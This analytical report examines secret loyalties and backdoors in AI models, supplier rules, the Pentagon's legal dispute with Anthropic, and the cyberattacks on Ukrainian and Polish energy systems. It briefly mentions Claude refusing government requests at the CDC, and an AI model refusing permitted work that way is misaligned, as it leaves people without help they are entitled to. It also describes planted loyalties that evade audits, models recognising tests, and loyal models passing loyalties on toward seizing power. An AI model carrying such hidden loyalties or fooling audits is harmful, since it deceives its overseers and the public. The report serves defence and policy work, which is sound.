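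xAI has already had an incident with an insider. In May 2025 somebody changed Grok's system prompt without permission, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company had a review process for such changes and that whoever made this one got round it. The case is good evidence that one person can alter a model that the public is using. It is weak evidence that one person can do so secretly, because users noticed almost at once.

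Changing a model's weights takes more work than editing its instructions. It uses a lot of computing power and often involves colleagues, any of whom might report it. Banerjee thinks planting a serious loyalty will probably be too hard for one researcher without a great deal of help from AI. He expects attackers to wait until AI systems can do most AI research and then direct one of them to plant the loyalty. An insider would then need fewer human accomplices, but would have to give the AI written instructions, which the company could monitor.

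### Why powerful models raise the stakes

Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. A model that slightly favoured one supplier could affect thousands of decisions without any single answer looking wrong. In the gravest scenario in this literature, an AI company relies on a secretly loyal model to develop the next one, and each model could pass its loyalty on to its successor. The principal might eventually control systems powerful enough to help it seize power in a country.

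This depends on forecasts that may be wrong. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in June 2026 that models did not yet have the awareness, intelligence or independence to scheme for an attacker, though they expected this to change soon. Competitors' models would not share a loyalty hidden in one company's models, and could expose it. But Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest. The lesser harms, such as a steady bias in public contracts, would require neither such abilities nor such a lead. The council's model would need only to understand whose interests it served and to write a plausible briefing.

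### What the experiments have shown

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted loyalties in small test models, and some of the models passed audits by people who could only question them. This is the main experimental support for the claim that the threat is already partly real, but the loyalties were narrow and the researchers had full control of the training. Researchers are still studying how broad a planted loyalty can be, in projects listed on *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. A broad loyalty might be easier to catch, since the model would act on it more often.

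The people making these arguments also work closely together. The research agenda that Kwon and others posted in May 2026 has ten authors, including Lamerton, Roger, Banerjee and Tom Davidson of Forethought. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups.

The claim that the threat is "addressable" rests on the small number of plausible principals, the people a model might secretly serve. A model that develops bad aims by accident could have almost any aim, but a secret loyalty has to be planted, and few people are both able and likely to do that. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, such as heads of hostile governments and of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every employee with suitable access. Testing each principal in 100 situations, 20 times each, would take 50,000 conversations for the short list and 4 million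 for the longest, which an automated tester could manage. These tests could still miss a loyalty, because a narrow one may depend on a condition that none of the 100 situations includes, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

The agenda calls for researchers to build test models with loyalties of different breadths, measure how well existing defences detect those loyalties, and find out which ways of planting them are practical. It also covers protecting the systems used for training and monitoring, and detecting or removing a loyalty in a finished model. Publishing full instructions for building the test models would help attackers, so researchers may have to describe the models without explaining how they made them.

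### Controls on data, code and weights

Banerjee and Aarne want at least two people to approve any change to the training data or the programs that filter it, and any release of a new model. They would also divide the filtering work between teams, so that no single insider knows how to get past all the filters. Once the model is in use, the company would regularly compare the model's hash with that of the approved version, to check that nobody has swapped it.

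Two-person approval fails if the second person is careless or takes orders from the first. At an AI company the reviewer may work for the executive who wants the change, so the reviewer needs to be someone the executive cannot dismiss. Banerjee and Aarne also propose that US intelligence agencies stage attacks on AI companies to test their defences. Without such exercises, most of the evidence for these controls comes from ordinary software.

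A tamper-evident log would record who changed what. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. An insider could hide the alteration only by rewriting every later entry, and even that would fail if an outsider kept a copy of the latest hash. Davidson's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Forethought, 2026) calls for companies to record all training data so that nobody can secretly change the record. Auditors could then search it after training, when they know more about what to look for.

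Logging the weights takes much more storage. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 training steps would need 200,000 terabytes. Auditors also cannot easily repeat the training and compare results, as rebuilders do with compiled programs, because large training runs do not normally give exactly the same weights twice. A difference would therefore not be evidence of tampering. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on training that gives repeatable results.

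Dataset monitoring has been tested more directly. Lamerton and Roger found that a monitor could pick out planted examples even when they were a small share of the data. But Draganov and colleagues have shown that harmless-looking examples can carry a bias past filters, and nobody knows how far this would work for a loyalty with a broad aim. A saboteur might also weaken the filter, so Banerjee and Aarne suggest regularly testing it with examples it should reject.

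### A last stage of training

Davidson suggests letting the defenders "move last". A company could hand the nearly finished model to a separate trusted team, which would train it further on data that it alone controls. Anyone who planted a loyalty earlier would be unable to respond. It is unclear whether the team could remove a loyalty it had not found. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove backdoors with fixed triggers, and planting extra backdoors and then removing them weakened only some of the others. Davidson lists a similar method as a question for research, so it is too early to rely on it against a loyalty.

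The arrangement also has a practical problem because companies keep training and updating their models after release, so there may be no last stage. The trusted team would have to process every update, and its members would become the most valuable people for an attacker to recruit.

### Outside auditors

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. Outside auditors often have no more access than the team that failed. An audit is therefore much less useful if the company decides what the auditors may see.

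The foundation's main concern is who would do the auditing. The US agencies able to test models for hidden loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also awards contracts to AI companies and licenses exports of their chips. These agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to China or to a company's chief executive, but less reason to look for loyalty to the president. The foundation proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps inside the Government Accountability Office, and says independent researchers could start now by testing commercial models. Congress has its own political interests, so having several auditors who publish their results would help.

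### What companies and governments have adopted

After the incident in May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review and to monitor its answers around the clock. These measures protect the model's instructions but not its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic test their models for political bias, according to Banerjee and Aarne, and Davidson cites Anthropic's audits of finished models as good practice. In January 2026 Davidson suspected that leading companies audited finished models but neither tracked all their training data nor reliably prevented swaps. In May Banerjee was not confident that they had the monitoring, logging and security they needed. Both were judging from outside, and companies may have good reasons to keep their controls confidential.

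The US State Department has a test for Chinese Communist Party narratives in AI models. Banerjee and Aarne regard such bias as the least worrying form of subversion, because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking the same political questions. In June 2026 they were still recommending that the government write voluntary security standards for AI development and set up a centre for companies and agencies to share information about attacks.

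Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The United States already buys from several, though not necessarily to guard against secret loyalties. In August 2025 its General Services Administration signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the Pentagon made deals with four AI companies the same year. Having several providers would expose a secret loyalty in one model only if officials put the same questions to the others and investigated any differences.

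## Government rules for suppliers: evidence or exclusion

Governments buy so much software that they can set conditions an ordinary customer could not. Some ask every supplier for evidence of how it makes its products, and some refuse to buy from a supplier they distrust. The United States has done both. It began asking for evidence after the SolarWinds attack but has since dropped most of the requirement. The European Union has written a similar requirement into law. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, eight months after signing a contract with the company.

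### Component lists and signed statements

In May 2021, five months after FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which aimed to have federal agencies buy only software whose makers followed secure practices. The order led to two kinds of document.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program. Under the Commerce Department's minimum standard of July 2021, it must give each component's name, version and supplier, and show which components depend on which. Agencies could ask for an SBOM but did not have to.

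The other document, a signed statement of secure development, was compulsory. On a form that the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in March 2024, a senior executive confirms that the supplier separates and monitors its build systems, requires more than a password to log in, records where its code comes from and checks that code for known flaws. Knowingly signing a false statement can be a crime.

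A component list is most useful after somebody has found a problem. On the day Freund published his findings about XZ Utils, an organisation with good lists could have found every copy of the two bad versions within minutes. A day earlier, the same lists would have shown only a respected component in its newest version. At SolarWinds the backdoor was inside the company's own component, so even an accurate list would not have revealed it. Similarly, an AI developer's list of datasets would not identify 250 poisoned documents within them.

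The signed statement describes how a company works, not what is in its product. It might have helped at SolarWinds, because the practices on the form make a build harder to tamper with, and an executive who has to sign has a reason to ask whether staff follow them. But nobody can vouch for the absence of a backdoor they don't know about. The head of the payroll firm could have signed in good faith, and a supplier that had planted a backdoor would have signed too.

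In January 2025 President Biden ordered a stricter version, in which suppliers would send CISA evidence along with their statements and CISA would check it. President Trump cancelled this in June 2025. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the memoranda that had made the statements compulsory, calling the process burdensome and unproven. Each agency now decides what to ask suppliers for, and may still use the form or request a list of software components. The budget office's criticism was partly fair, since the government mostly took suppliers at their word, but the cancelled checks would have dealt with that.

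### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation, covers most products containing software sold in the EU, from doorbells to operating systems. Its main duties start in December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, provide security updates, normally for at least five years, and draw up a list of components that regulators can demand. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most manufacturers will assess their own compliance, but makers of some products, such as firewalls, will need an outside assessor.

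The component list only has to cover top-level dependencies, so a list for the login service that Jia Tan attacked could have stopped at libsystemd and left out the compression library with the backdoor.

The reporting duties took effect first, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and later a final report. It must also inform affected users. Severe incidents include those that could put malicious code into a product, so an attack like the one on SolarWinds would count.

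These reports cannot reveal a backdoor that nobody has noticed, because the reporting deadline starts only when the manufacturer knows about the problem. But under rules like these, a company in Juniper's position would at least have to tell regulators what it had found. In October 2023 dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that collecting reports of unrepaired flaws would create an attractive target for spies. The final text lets authorities delay passing on a report in exceptional cases, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

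Unpaid volunteers such as Lasse Collin have no such duties. A company that builds a volunteer's component into its product must take reasonable care in choosing it and must report any flaw it finds to the maintainer. This puts the work on companies that can afford it, but a careful company would still have found little wrong with XZ Utils in February 2024.

### Kaspersky and Huawei

A government can exclude a supplier without finding a backdoor. It usually bases its case on who could pressure the supplier and how much access the product has.

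In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, and Congress then banned it from government systems. The published case was that antivirus software can read every file on a computer, that some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and that Russian law could compel the company to help. That October, newspapers reported that Israeli spies had watched Russian hackers use the software to search for American secrets. Kaspersky denied helping anyone. It said its program had copied NSA hacking tools from one home computer because it recognised them as malware, and that the company had deleted them. Either account could be true without a backdoor, because antivirus software normally searches files and sends suspicious ones to its maker.

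Kaspersky let outsiders inspect its source code from 2018, but in 2024 the US Commerce Department banned sales to all American customers. The government has not published the intelligence behind the ban. Inspection could not have settled whether the product was safe, because antivirus software updates itself constantly and any update could change what it does.

More evidence is public about Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, and it concerns poor workmanship. In 2012 the US House Intelligence Committee advised American companies against using Huawei but put part of its evidence in a classified annex. In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported American officials' claim that Huawei could secretly use the access built into networks for the police. Huawei denied it, and the officials published no proof.

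Britain instead set up a centre, paid for by Huawei, where security-cleared staff examined the company's code. In 2019 its oversight board reported that the staff had found serious defects, which British officials did not attribute to the Chinese state. The staff also could not confirm that the source code they had read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's builds were not reproducible. In July 2020 Britain ordered its operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that American sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chips, so its future equipment would be harder to check. The minister estimated a cost of up to £2 billion and a delay of two to three years. In the United States, small operators estimated that they would need about $5 billion to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company.

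### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Anthropic case began with a disagreement over contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million.

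That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet be trusted with such warfare, and that existing law had not foreseen the surveillance AI makes possible.

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened after a military operation in January 2026. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In a comment to another supplier, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

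On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that last order.

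Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that no American company had publicly received this label before. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's risk assessment, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

### "Subvert" and "manipulate"

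The older of the two laws, from 2010, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." a national security system in order to spy on it or impair it. In its 2012 instructions for applying the law, the Pentagon described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a similar definition, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), but with two important differences.

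| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Last of the listed acts | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |

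In the California case, Judge Rita Lin held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert acts and hacks, and that Anthropic had stated its position openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had not seriously considered milder measures. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

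The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and so manipulates how it works. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". But the majority considered motive irrelevant because the statute concerns what Anthropic does, "not why Anthropic does it". It had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about the 2010 law, which refers to an adversary.

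The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas points out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years without suffering for it, and that Hegseth acted only when the negotiations failed.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and therefore covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. Her reading makes better sense of the list. If "manipulate" covers any deliberate influence on how a product works, Congress had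 no need to mention sabotage. The majority's best point is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, presumably for a reason. But that change widens the range of people who might sabotage a system, and does not obviously turn an open refusal into sabotage.

On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, that the government had urged the court to refuse. Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026) thinks this one probably will, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling still stands, so the Pentagon can enforce only the designation under the 2018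 law. That designation bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from its contractors' work for it, but not from the rest of the government.

### The argument from influence

Michael's four-page assessment of 2 March contains the argument that matters most for subversion. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

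The claim that Anthropic could alter Claude mid-operation did not hold up in the lawsuits. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or switch off a model running on the Pentagon's systems. A deployed model does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before deciding whether to use it. The ban on two uses was a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

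The appeals court still found enough influence to justify the designation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Katsas also noted that Claude had refused government requests more than once, including at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

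The government could have argued that the Pentagon cannot rule out a backdoor in Claude by testing it, whatever Anthropic's intentions, because ordinary tests do not reveal a well-made trigger. That would have been a better technical argument than the one it made. Lin gave weight to the Pentagon's testing, and nobody in the case disputed that it would catch hidden flaws.

However, this is equally true of every other company's model. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box AI, and Lin observed that many suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update. That left the question of trust, and government lawyers argued that Anthropic's hostile public statements made it more likely to turn to sabotage. A quarrel can supply a motive, but hostile statements are weak evidence because someone planning sabotage has good reason to seem agreeable.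 Jia Tan spent two years being helpful, and no dispute with a customer hinted at the SolarWinds backdoor.

The government's conduct also suggests that it was not very worried about sabotage. Trump's order let the Pentagon keep using Claude for up to six months. By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, and the NSA had reportedly begun to use it.

A narrower version of the government's argument does not depend on sabotage. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but stresses the uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). A commander needs to know whether a system will refuse an order. But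 this is a question about whether the product suits the job, and the buyer can answer much of it by reading the contract and testing the system on the intended tasks. A refusal is also visible to the person whose request it blocks, unlike the hidden account in the payroll program.

### What exclusion protects against, and what it costs

Unlike asking for evidence, exclusion works even if a backdoor is impossible to find. When a supplier answers to a hostile state and its product has wide access and frequent updates, as with Kaspersky, excluding it is a reasonable precaution even without proof of subversion.

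In Anthropic's case, nobody pointed to a hostile state, and there were no reports that the Pentagon's audit of its existing Claude models had found tampering. Excluding the company ensured that the Pentagon would not depend on a supplier whose terms it rejected. Ending the contract would have achieved most of this, as Anthropic's lawyer argued (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026), and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government replied that ending its own contract would not keep Claude out of its contractors' products. The appeals court accepted the government's preference for a "clean break" over checking Claude's uses system by system, while Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors.

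Excluding one supplier also does not make the next one safe. The replacement model is just as hard to inspect, and an insider at its developer could plant a secret loyalty in it. Juniper, SolarWinds and TanStack were victims of attackers, and no government had reason to ban them before the attacks.

Excluding Anthropic hurts contractors and the Pentagon as well as the company. Anthropic's executives have spoken of billions of dollars in lost business, though the appeals court doubted the damage to the company's reputation, noting that its reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. Contractors have to find out which of their tools contain Claude, and the rules leave it unclear whether they must remove it from software that only indirectly supports their government work, such as an accounting program. The Pentagon also has one fewer model to compare with the others when it checks them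 for bias.

The ruling could reach far beyond AI. National Law Review points out that a software company able to cut off a customer who does not pay, or to send out updates, could now count as a supply chain risk. *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* (Lyskawa, 2026) suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. That would be bad for security. If a supplier's motives don't matter, disclosing a restriction draws attention to it and gives the supplier no legal protection, so some suppliers may prefer to build in limits without disclosing them. The Pentagon would then know less about how its systems behave.

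## Attacks on electricity supply: Ukraine, Poland and dormant access

The Pentagon's lawyers argued that a supplier might disable an AI model in the middle of an operation. Attackers have already done something similar to electricity systems, using much older technology. Attacks in 2015 and 2016 cut off power to customers in Ukraine. In December 2025, attackers damaged equipment at more than 30 sites in Poland, though no customer there lost power or heat.

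### How operators control a grid

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations must produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. If they produce too little, the frequency of the current drops below its normal 50 hertz (60 in North America). Power stations correct small differences automatically. Engineers in a control room handle larger ones with a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects measurements and sends commands. At each substation, a remote terminal unit (RTU) passes these commands to equipment such as circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect lines. Inside a power station, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run the pumps and turbines.

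Much grid equipment keeps working when the control room loses contact with it. Wind turbines go on generating, and protection relays in substations still detect short circuits and open the breakers. Engineers can also drive to a substation and work the breakers by hand. Operators keep reserves for the sudden loss of a large power station. In continental Europe these amount to 3 gigawatts, about the output of two of the largest nuclear reactors.

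### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015 intruders opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. This left around 230,000 people without electricity, according to Security Affairs' *Russia-linked Sandworm APT implicated in major cyber attack on Poland's power grid*. The intruders had entered the companies' networks months earlier through emails with infected attachments, and had learned to use the operators' control programs. Staff at one company watched the intruders move the cursor across a screen and open breakers. The intruders also corrupted the firmware (built-in software) of devices that linked the substations to the control rooms, so that operators could not close the breakers remotely. They erased computers and flooded a call centre with calls.

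Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and customers had power again within one to six hours. The control centres were still not working normally two months later. The companies' older equipment and their staff's experience with manual switching probably shortened the blackout.

The next attack hit a transmission substation near Kyiv just before midnight on 17 December 2016. It cut off power equal to about a fifth of the city's demand for roughly an hour, until engineers restored the supply by hand. This time a program called Industroyer sent commands to the breakers in the equipment's own communication protocol, so nobody had to move a cursor. Analysts later concluded that its makers had also tried to disable protection relays, so that engineers would damage equipment when they switched it back on. This failed because of a mistake in the program. In April 2022, according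 to the Slovak security company ESET, Ukrainian defenders stopped an attack that used a new version of Industroyer.

### Poland: 30 wind and solar sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant, and an unrelated manufacturer. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes the attacks in detail.

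The attackers targeted the substations that connect the farms to the grid. Each substation had a firewall that also let staff log in from the internet without a second proof of identity. The attackers had administrator rights on these firewalls, but they erased the logs, so nobody could establish exactly how they gained those rights. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords across many sites, so one stolen password may have given access to several. Behind the firewalls, much of the equipment still had the manufacturer's default password.

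| Equipment | Its normal job | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi RTUs | Exchange measurements and commands with the grid operator | Uploaded corrupted firmware, so that the units restarted endlessly |
| Mikronika RTUs | The same | Deleted the files |
| Protection relays (two cases) | Detect faults and disconnect equipment | Deleted essential files, so that the relays shut down |
| Display computers at some sites | Show the state of the substation | Ran DynoWiper, a program that destroys files |
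| Moxa converters | Connect older equipment to the network | Reset them, changed the passwords and gave them addresses nobody could reach |
| Firewalls | Control access from the internet | Reset them, which also erased evidence |

The grid operators could no longer monitor or control the farms, but the farms kept generating, partly because they are designed to produce electricity without their RTUs. Polish grid operators also usually accept data from such sites only through a simple serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at a farm to reach the operator's network.

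Luck partly limited the damage. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation at these sites, but instead destroyed the devices they could have used to do it. Their partly automated attack also skipped the rest of a network section if it failed on one device, and display computers with a different administrator password survived. Even if all 30 farms had stopped, CERT Polska's analysis indicates that the Polish grid would have remained stable. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* points out that the attacks in Ukraine hit central targets, whereas those in Poland hit many small sites, which often have less money for security and are not covered by the rules for large power stations. An attacker who reached many more of these sites could do more harm.

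### Poland: two heat and power plants

The large plant supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Suspicious activity in its network began in March 2025. By July somebody had copied the database of all its users' credentials and taken a particular interest in computers with "scada" in their names. CERT Polska thinks the pattern suggests that the same people returned at the end of the year, but could not prove it.

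On 29 December the attackers used the plant's own system for managing Windows computers to distribute DynoWiper. Antivirus software did not recognise the file. Another security program, which monitored what other programs did, had placed decoy files on the computers and raised an alarm when something began to change them. This stopped the destruction on more than 100 machines where the wiper had already started. The attackers altered the wiper and tried again the same day, but failed. The decoy files were good design, but the detection came late, since the intruders may have been in the network for nine months by then.

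The smaller plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people, and the attack there succeeded in stopping machinery. Poland's prime minister had said in January that the attackers had hit two heat plants, as The Hacker News' *Hackers breach Polish power plant* (2026) notes, but the details became public only on 8 August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs the route:

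1. The attackers entered a wind farm's network through its firewall and logged in to a cellular router there.
2. The router belonged to a private mobile data network through which the local grid operator communicates with remote equipment. The network's settings let any device on it contact any other.
3. From 18 December they searched this network and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password.
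4. The controller was also connected to the plant's industrial network. They spent the following days exploring that network, and on Christmas Day they connected to three of the plant's PLCs.
5. On the morning of 29 December they stopped the PLCs and set passwords to prevent staff from restarting them. A steam turbine and the system that purifies the plant's process water shut down.

The wind farm and the heat plant had no connection other than this shared network. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that reached an industrial network in this way, and found that the faulty setting was common in Poland.

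The plant's operators began recovering at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the PLCs and reloaded the control programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The reset deleted the PLCs' logs, which hindered the investigation. Speed mattered more at the time, because it was midwinter and the staff did not know they had been attacked. Contractors were doing maintenance that week, and the company assumed that one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake.

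The company reported the stoppage for information only, but CERT Polska knew of the other attacks that day and decided to investigate. The attackers had ruined the controller they came through and reset the router at the wind farm. But the router ran an old version of its software that kept its event records through a reset, and The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that this made it possible to reconstruct the attack. Without the other attacks, the plant would probably have gone on blaming its contractors. The XZ Utils and SolarWinds backdoors were also discovered because somebody followed up an oddity that was easy to explain away.

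Officials have disagreed about how much danger Poland was in. One minister said the country had come "very close" to a blackout, while the prime minister said the system was never at risk. In July 2026 the British government said 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska's findings support the prime minister about the electricity grid. The danger to heating was greater, but it is unclear whether the wiper would have interrupted the large plant's heat supply, because ESET found nothing in the wiper that could operate industrial equipment.

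### Who attacked Poland

ESET attributed the wiper, DynoWiper, to Sandworm with medium confidence, mainly because the wiper and the script that distributed it resembled earlier Sandworm tools. Sandworm is usually blamed for both Ukrainian blackouts and is commonly linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

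CERT Polska found that the servers and hacked routers the attackers had connected through largely matched the equipment of another group, which security companies call Static Tundra or Berserk Bear and link to the FSB, Russia's security service. It considered DynoWiper too generally similar to Sandworm's tools to show who made it. The wiper used against the manufacturer did not help identify the attackers either, because a language model had apparently written much of it and it had no distinctive style.

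These findings can both be true, because ESET attributes only the destruction of data to Sandworm and does not know how the attackers got in. ESET also says that another group gave Sandworm access to victims in Ukraine in 2025. The disagreement is also about which of two services of the same state was responsible. In July 2026 the UK and EU governments blamed Centre 16, the FSB's signals intelligence arm, for the attack, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that the Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out such operations. CERT Polska has not named anyone for the attack on the smaller plant.

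### Sabotage without a hidden function

The attacks in Ukraine and Poland were break-ins followed by sabotage. The attackers mostly used stolen or default passwords, and the damage was obvious within hours, even when its cause was unclear. They did not hide malicious functions in products that the owners continued to trust. Better passwords, two-factor authentication and separate networks would have stopped much of what happened in Poland, but would do little against a backdoor delivered in a signed update.

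They concealed some of their preparations. At some wind and solar farms they named a new firewall rule "Microsoft Update". At the manufacturer they left scripts in the firewall that collected a privileged user's password every week, so changing it would not have kept them out.

The corrupted RTU firmware came closest to subversion, because the units accepted a file that their manufacturer had not made. The attackers chose to break the units, but a more patient and skilled attacker might have uploaded firmware that worked normally and contained a backdoor, and the grid operators would have seen nothing wrong. Newer versions of Hitachi's firmware could check an update's digital signature, but none of the owners had switched the check on. The attackers could also have bypassed it through a flaw that Hitachi later repaired.

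Sandworm has used subversion too. In 2017 it spread a destructive program called NotPetya by compromising M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program.

### Volt Typhoon

The intruders at the large Polish plant may have waited nine months before doing harm. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States says works for the Chinese state, has kept its access to some networks for much longer. In February 2024 several US agencies, including the FBI, warned in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that they had found the group in the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In some cases it had been there for "at least five years", according to the Australian cyber security agency, which also published the warning (ASD's ACSC, 2024).

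Volt Typhoon is hard to notice because it logs in with real accounts and uses the administrative tools already installed on its victims' computers, so there may be no malicious file for a scanner to find. In November 2023 the FBI alerted the electricity and water utility of Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts, to an intrusion. Investigators found that the group had been in the network for more than 300 days and had collected information about how the utility ran its grid.

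According to the NSA, the intruders were preparing to disrupt or destroy industrial equipment in a major crisis. The agencies infer this partly from the choice of victims, since a small water company has few secrets worth years of spying. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence that the intruders had access is stronger than the evidence that they planned sabotage, because nobody has reported an outage caused by Volt Typhoon. China has publicly denied responsibility, but in April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting with American officials.

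The FBI disrupted Volt Typhoon's network of hacked home and office routers in December 2023, but the group was already building a replacement. Researchers at the American network company Lumen, who published their findings on 28 October 2026, call it Silent Train. According to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026), the group connects to a victim through a chain of hacked devices. In the early chains it used each home device for one session and then restored it to its original state, so there was no lasting network to seize. Investigators also found that the group had altered or erased victims' logs in several cases.

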